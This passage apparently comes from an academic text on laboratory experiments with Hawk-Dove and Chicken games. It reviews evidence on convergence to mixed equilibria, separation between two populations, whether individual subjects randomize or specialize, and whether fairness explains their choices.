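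*Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games* (Bouchez and Friedman, 2000), a summary of these and later experiments, notes that the graphs suggest that in many cases where play seemed to have settled at an unstable mixed equilibrium, it was slowly moving away. The remark concerns coordination games, but two-population Chicken becomes a coordination game when the column players' actions are relabelled.

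Pairing subjects at random slows the movement further. If 70 percent of opponents are Hawks, Dove earns 0.3 points more than Hawk on average, but a Hawk who meets a single opponent earns either 0 or 15. A dozen rounds are far too few for subjects to notice the difference. Bouchez and Friedman report faster convergence when each subject earned the average payoff against all possible opponents, and when the screen showed the opponents' past choices. Simultaneous moves can also hide a small payoff advantage. When both groups respond to the last round at the same time, they may swing together between too many Hawks and too few, as the two players did in fictitious play.

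Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995), in *On the Origin of Convention*, ran longer series, of 45 to 70 rounds. In their main game, two subjects divided a dollar by asking for 60, 50 or 40 cents. If the requests were compatible, each subject received the amount requested. Otherwise, a subject who had asked for 60 received 30 cents and anyone else received nothing. Almost all subjects soon stopped asking for 50. The two remaining requests have the same pattern of best replies as Chicken, since the best reply to 40 is 60 and the best reply to 60 is 40. The order of the payoffs differs from Chicken because the worst outcome is for both to ask for 40. In the mixed equilibrium, each player asks for 60 with probability 6/7, or about 86 percent.

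In four sessions with one population of eight subjects, play settled with 72 to 78 percent of requests at 60 cents. Van Huyck and colleagues treat the shortfall from 86 percent as a systematic bias. But in so small a group, it matters that subjects never played against themselves. If six of the eight always ask for 60 and two always ask for 40, those two each face six opponents out of seven who ask for 60. Neither can gain by switching, and any of the other six would lose by switching. Requests for 60 would then make up 75 percent of the total, close to the observed share. Group size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a similar shortfall appeared in two of the two-population sessions, where this argument does not apply.

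In all eight sessions with two populations of seven players, behaviour in the first five rounds pointed towards one of the two unequal conventions, and the predicted convention emerged in five sessions. Oprea and colleagues call this weak evidence of convergence. Their test for a convention was lenient, since it required only that following the convention had become each group's best reply. In one of the five sessions, 46 percent of row players' final requests were still for 60 cents, although their role in the convention was to take 40. Even so, row and column players showed no statistically detectable difference in behaviour at the start of these sessions and clearly differed at the end.

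One of the five conventions appeared only after round 45, when most of the other sessions had already ended. This supports the view that shorter experiments stopped too early. But another session briefly met the test for a convention, then moved back, and was still close to the symmetric mix after 70 rounds. Subjects learned only the results of their own pairings, and Arigapudi and Heller show that mixing between two populations can be stable when people rely on a few trials. The three sessions without a convention might have been slowly leaving an unstable equilibrium, or they might have reached a state that such limited information made stable.

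### Meeting both groups in the laboratory

Benndorf and colleagues used the running example to test how much contact between groups separates them. Their model predicts that the groups begin to separate when κ, the share of each subject's payoff that comes from the other group, exceeds one half.

Benndorf and colleagues ran six sessions in Düsseldorf with 24 subjects each, divided into two groups of 12. Every session had six periods of three and a half minutes, one for each value of κ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, in varying order. The computer formed new groups and assigned new starting actions before each period. Subjects could switch actions at any time and saw both groups' shares of Hawks. The researchers measured the outcome over the last minute of each period.

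| Share of payoff from the other group, κ | Predicted gap in Hawk play | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.6 | 83 points | 31, 37 and 65 points in three sessions, about 15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 100 points | 70 to 95 points in five sessions, 45 in the other |
| 1 | 100 points | 93 points on average |

When subjects met only members of the other group, the two groups separated much more completely than in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, who observed a gap of 60 points. The periods were longer and the groups twice as large, though other differences between the experiments may also have contributed. At least 96 percent of every hawkish group played Hawk. The dovish groups deviated more, as in the earlier experiment, and nearly 20 percent of their members played Hawk in several sessions.

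The results are hard to interpret at κ = 0.6, where three of the six sessions barely separated. The theory predicts slow movement away from the mix at this value. Under the replicator dynamic, a small gap takes five times as long to grow as it does at κ = 1, so a period long enough to show separation at κ = 1 may be too short at 0.6. Errors could produce the same result, since the noisy-choice model that best fitted the data puts the threshold for separation just below 0.6. An experiment of this length cannot distinguish the two explanations so close to the threshold.

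At κ = 0.8, the groups in one session mixed for some time before they began to separate, and they were only 45 points apart at the end. In some other sessions, which group played Hawk more often changed several times. Benndorf and colleagues think that members of the dovish group sometimes played Hawk against their immediate interest, hoping to move both groups to the equilibrium that favoured their own. Their later study of 48 variants of such games again confirmed most of the theory but also found systematic deviations.

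These experiments are better than the earlier ones at distinguishing stable mixing from slow divergence, because the same method produces both outcomes. With the same subjects and periods of the same length, the two groups played Hawk at similar rates at low κ and diverged at high κ. If subjects were just slow or inattentive, the rates should have stayed similar under either kind of matching.

### Did individuals randomize?

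The share of Hawk choices alone cannot show whether individuals randomize or specialize in one action. Records of each subject's choices mostly suggest that individuals specialize.

The 2010 version of the study by Oprea and colleagues calls subjects specialists if they spent at least 80 percent of a period in one action. In the last five periods, half of those who mainly played Hawk were specialists in the one-population treatment, and about two thirds were in the two-population treatment. Subjects who mainly played Dove were less consistent, and in the one-population treatment the typical one played it less than 65 percent of the time. Overall, about half the subjects specialized, and Oprea and colleagues reject the hypothesis that everyone used the same mixed strategy. The rest still switched fairly often. The median subject in the two-population treatment switched ten times in the first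 period and five times in the last.

Someone who switches only a few times in two minutes could spend 80 percent of the period in one action by luck. Another clue is the gap of more than 20 points between the two groups in the one-population treatment, where Oprea and colleagues identified the more hawkish group by its average over the whole period. The gap would have been much smaller if subjects had kept randomizing independently every few seconds. By contrast, dividing eight permanent Hawks and four permanent Doves at random into two groups of six produces an average gap of 20 points.

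Subjects in such a small population also have a reason to specialize. With eight Hawks and four Doves, each Hawk faces seven Hawks among 11 opponents and earns 0.27 points more than by switching to Dove. Each Dove faces eight Hawks and earns 0.55 points more than by switching to Hawk. This division is therefore a strict equilibrium of the 12-player game. With two populations of six and four Hawks in each, every subject faces exactly two thirds Hawks and is indifferent, so nobody has a reason to keep the same strategy.

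Friedman likewise found that purification explained the mixed outcomes better than independent randomizing did. In Hawk-Dove, some subjects consistently chose Hawk and others Dove. The group data reported by Van Huyck and colleagues and by Benndorf and colleagues are compatible with both explanations.

### Fairness as a rival explanation

People might also choose Dove because they dislike unequal outcomes. Subjects who preferred the equal split between two Doves would play Hawk less often than predicted under both kinds of matching. Oprea and colleagues did not find less Hawk play than predicted, but Benndorf and colleagues did with the same payoffs. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez attribute the shortfall to noisy choices, although a preference for fairness would also reduce Hawk play. Risk aversion is a less obvious explanation in these designs, because subjects earned their average payoff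 against all opponents rather than the payoff from a single match.

Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008), in *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, tested motives more directly with 94 students at the University of Bari. Two Doves shared a prize equally, a Hawk facing a Dove took three quarters of it, and two Hawks got nothing. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, each player chooses Hawk half the time. Subjects first submitted a probability of playing Hawk and then said how they would respond to each action by the other player. Both answers affected their payment.

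| Response to the other player | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Best reply: Hawk to Dove, and Dove to Hawk | 53% |
| Always Dove | 30% |
| Always Hawk | 6% |
| Reciprocate: Dove to Dove, and Hawk to Hawk | 5% |
| Equal chances, not classified | 5% |

Most subjects therefore acted in their own financial interest, and very few reciprocated. Most of the large group who always chose Dove ranked the possible outcomes in a self-interested order when asked to do so without payment, which suggests that they did not choose Dove out of generosity. Neugebauer and colleagues found less reciprocity than is usual in other bargaining experiments. They suggest that generosity costs more in Chicken, since a player who chooses Dove lets the other take three quarters.

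In their first answers, only five of the 94 subjects submitted the equilibrium mix of 50 percent, while 65 chose an action for certain. Dove was significantly more common than Hawk. Because the subjects never learned from repeated play, their choices cannot show whether a mixed population would be stable. But a population can reach the mixed equilibrium even if some members always play the same action. If 30 percent always play Dove and 6 percent always play Hawk, the remaining 64 percent can bring the overall share of Hawks to one half by playing Hawk about 69 percent of the time.

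Fairness is also a poor explanation for the main result of Oprea and colleagues. The same subjects played for the same payoffs in both treatments, and the unequal outcome emerged only when the matching allowed it. A dislike of inequality would have worked against that outcome. It may help explain why some members of the dovish groups kept playing Hawk, but their weaker financial incentive to yield or a hope of reversing the roles could also explain this.

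More recent experiments examine what leads individuals to fight or yield. *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?*, a 2026 working paper, varies the harshness of conflict and the time subjects have to decide. Some must choose quickly, while others must wait, and some of those who wait must also explain their choice in writing. This design is suited to studying how people choose, rather than whether a population stays near a mix of fighting and yielding.

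Visible roles can make an unequal outcome easier to reach. In the experiment reported in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020), some subjects possessed the contested asset, and subjects coordinated most when that possession had been earned. Possession led only to the bourgeois convention, in which the possessor stands firm and the other player yields, and not to the reverse.
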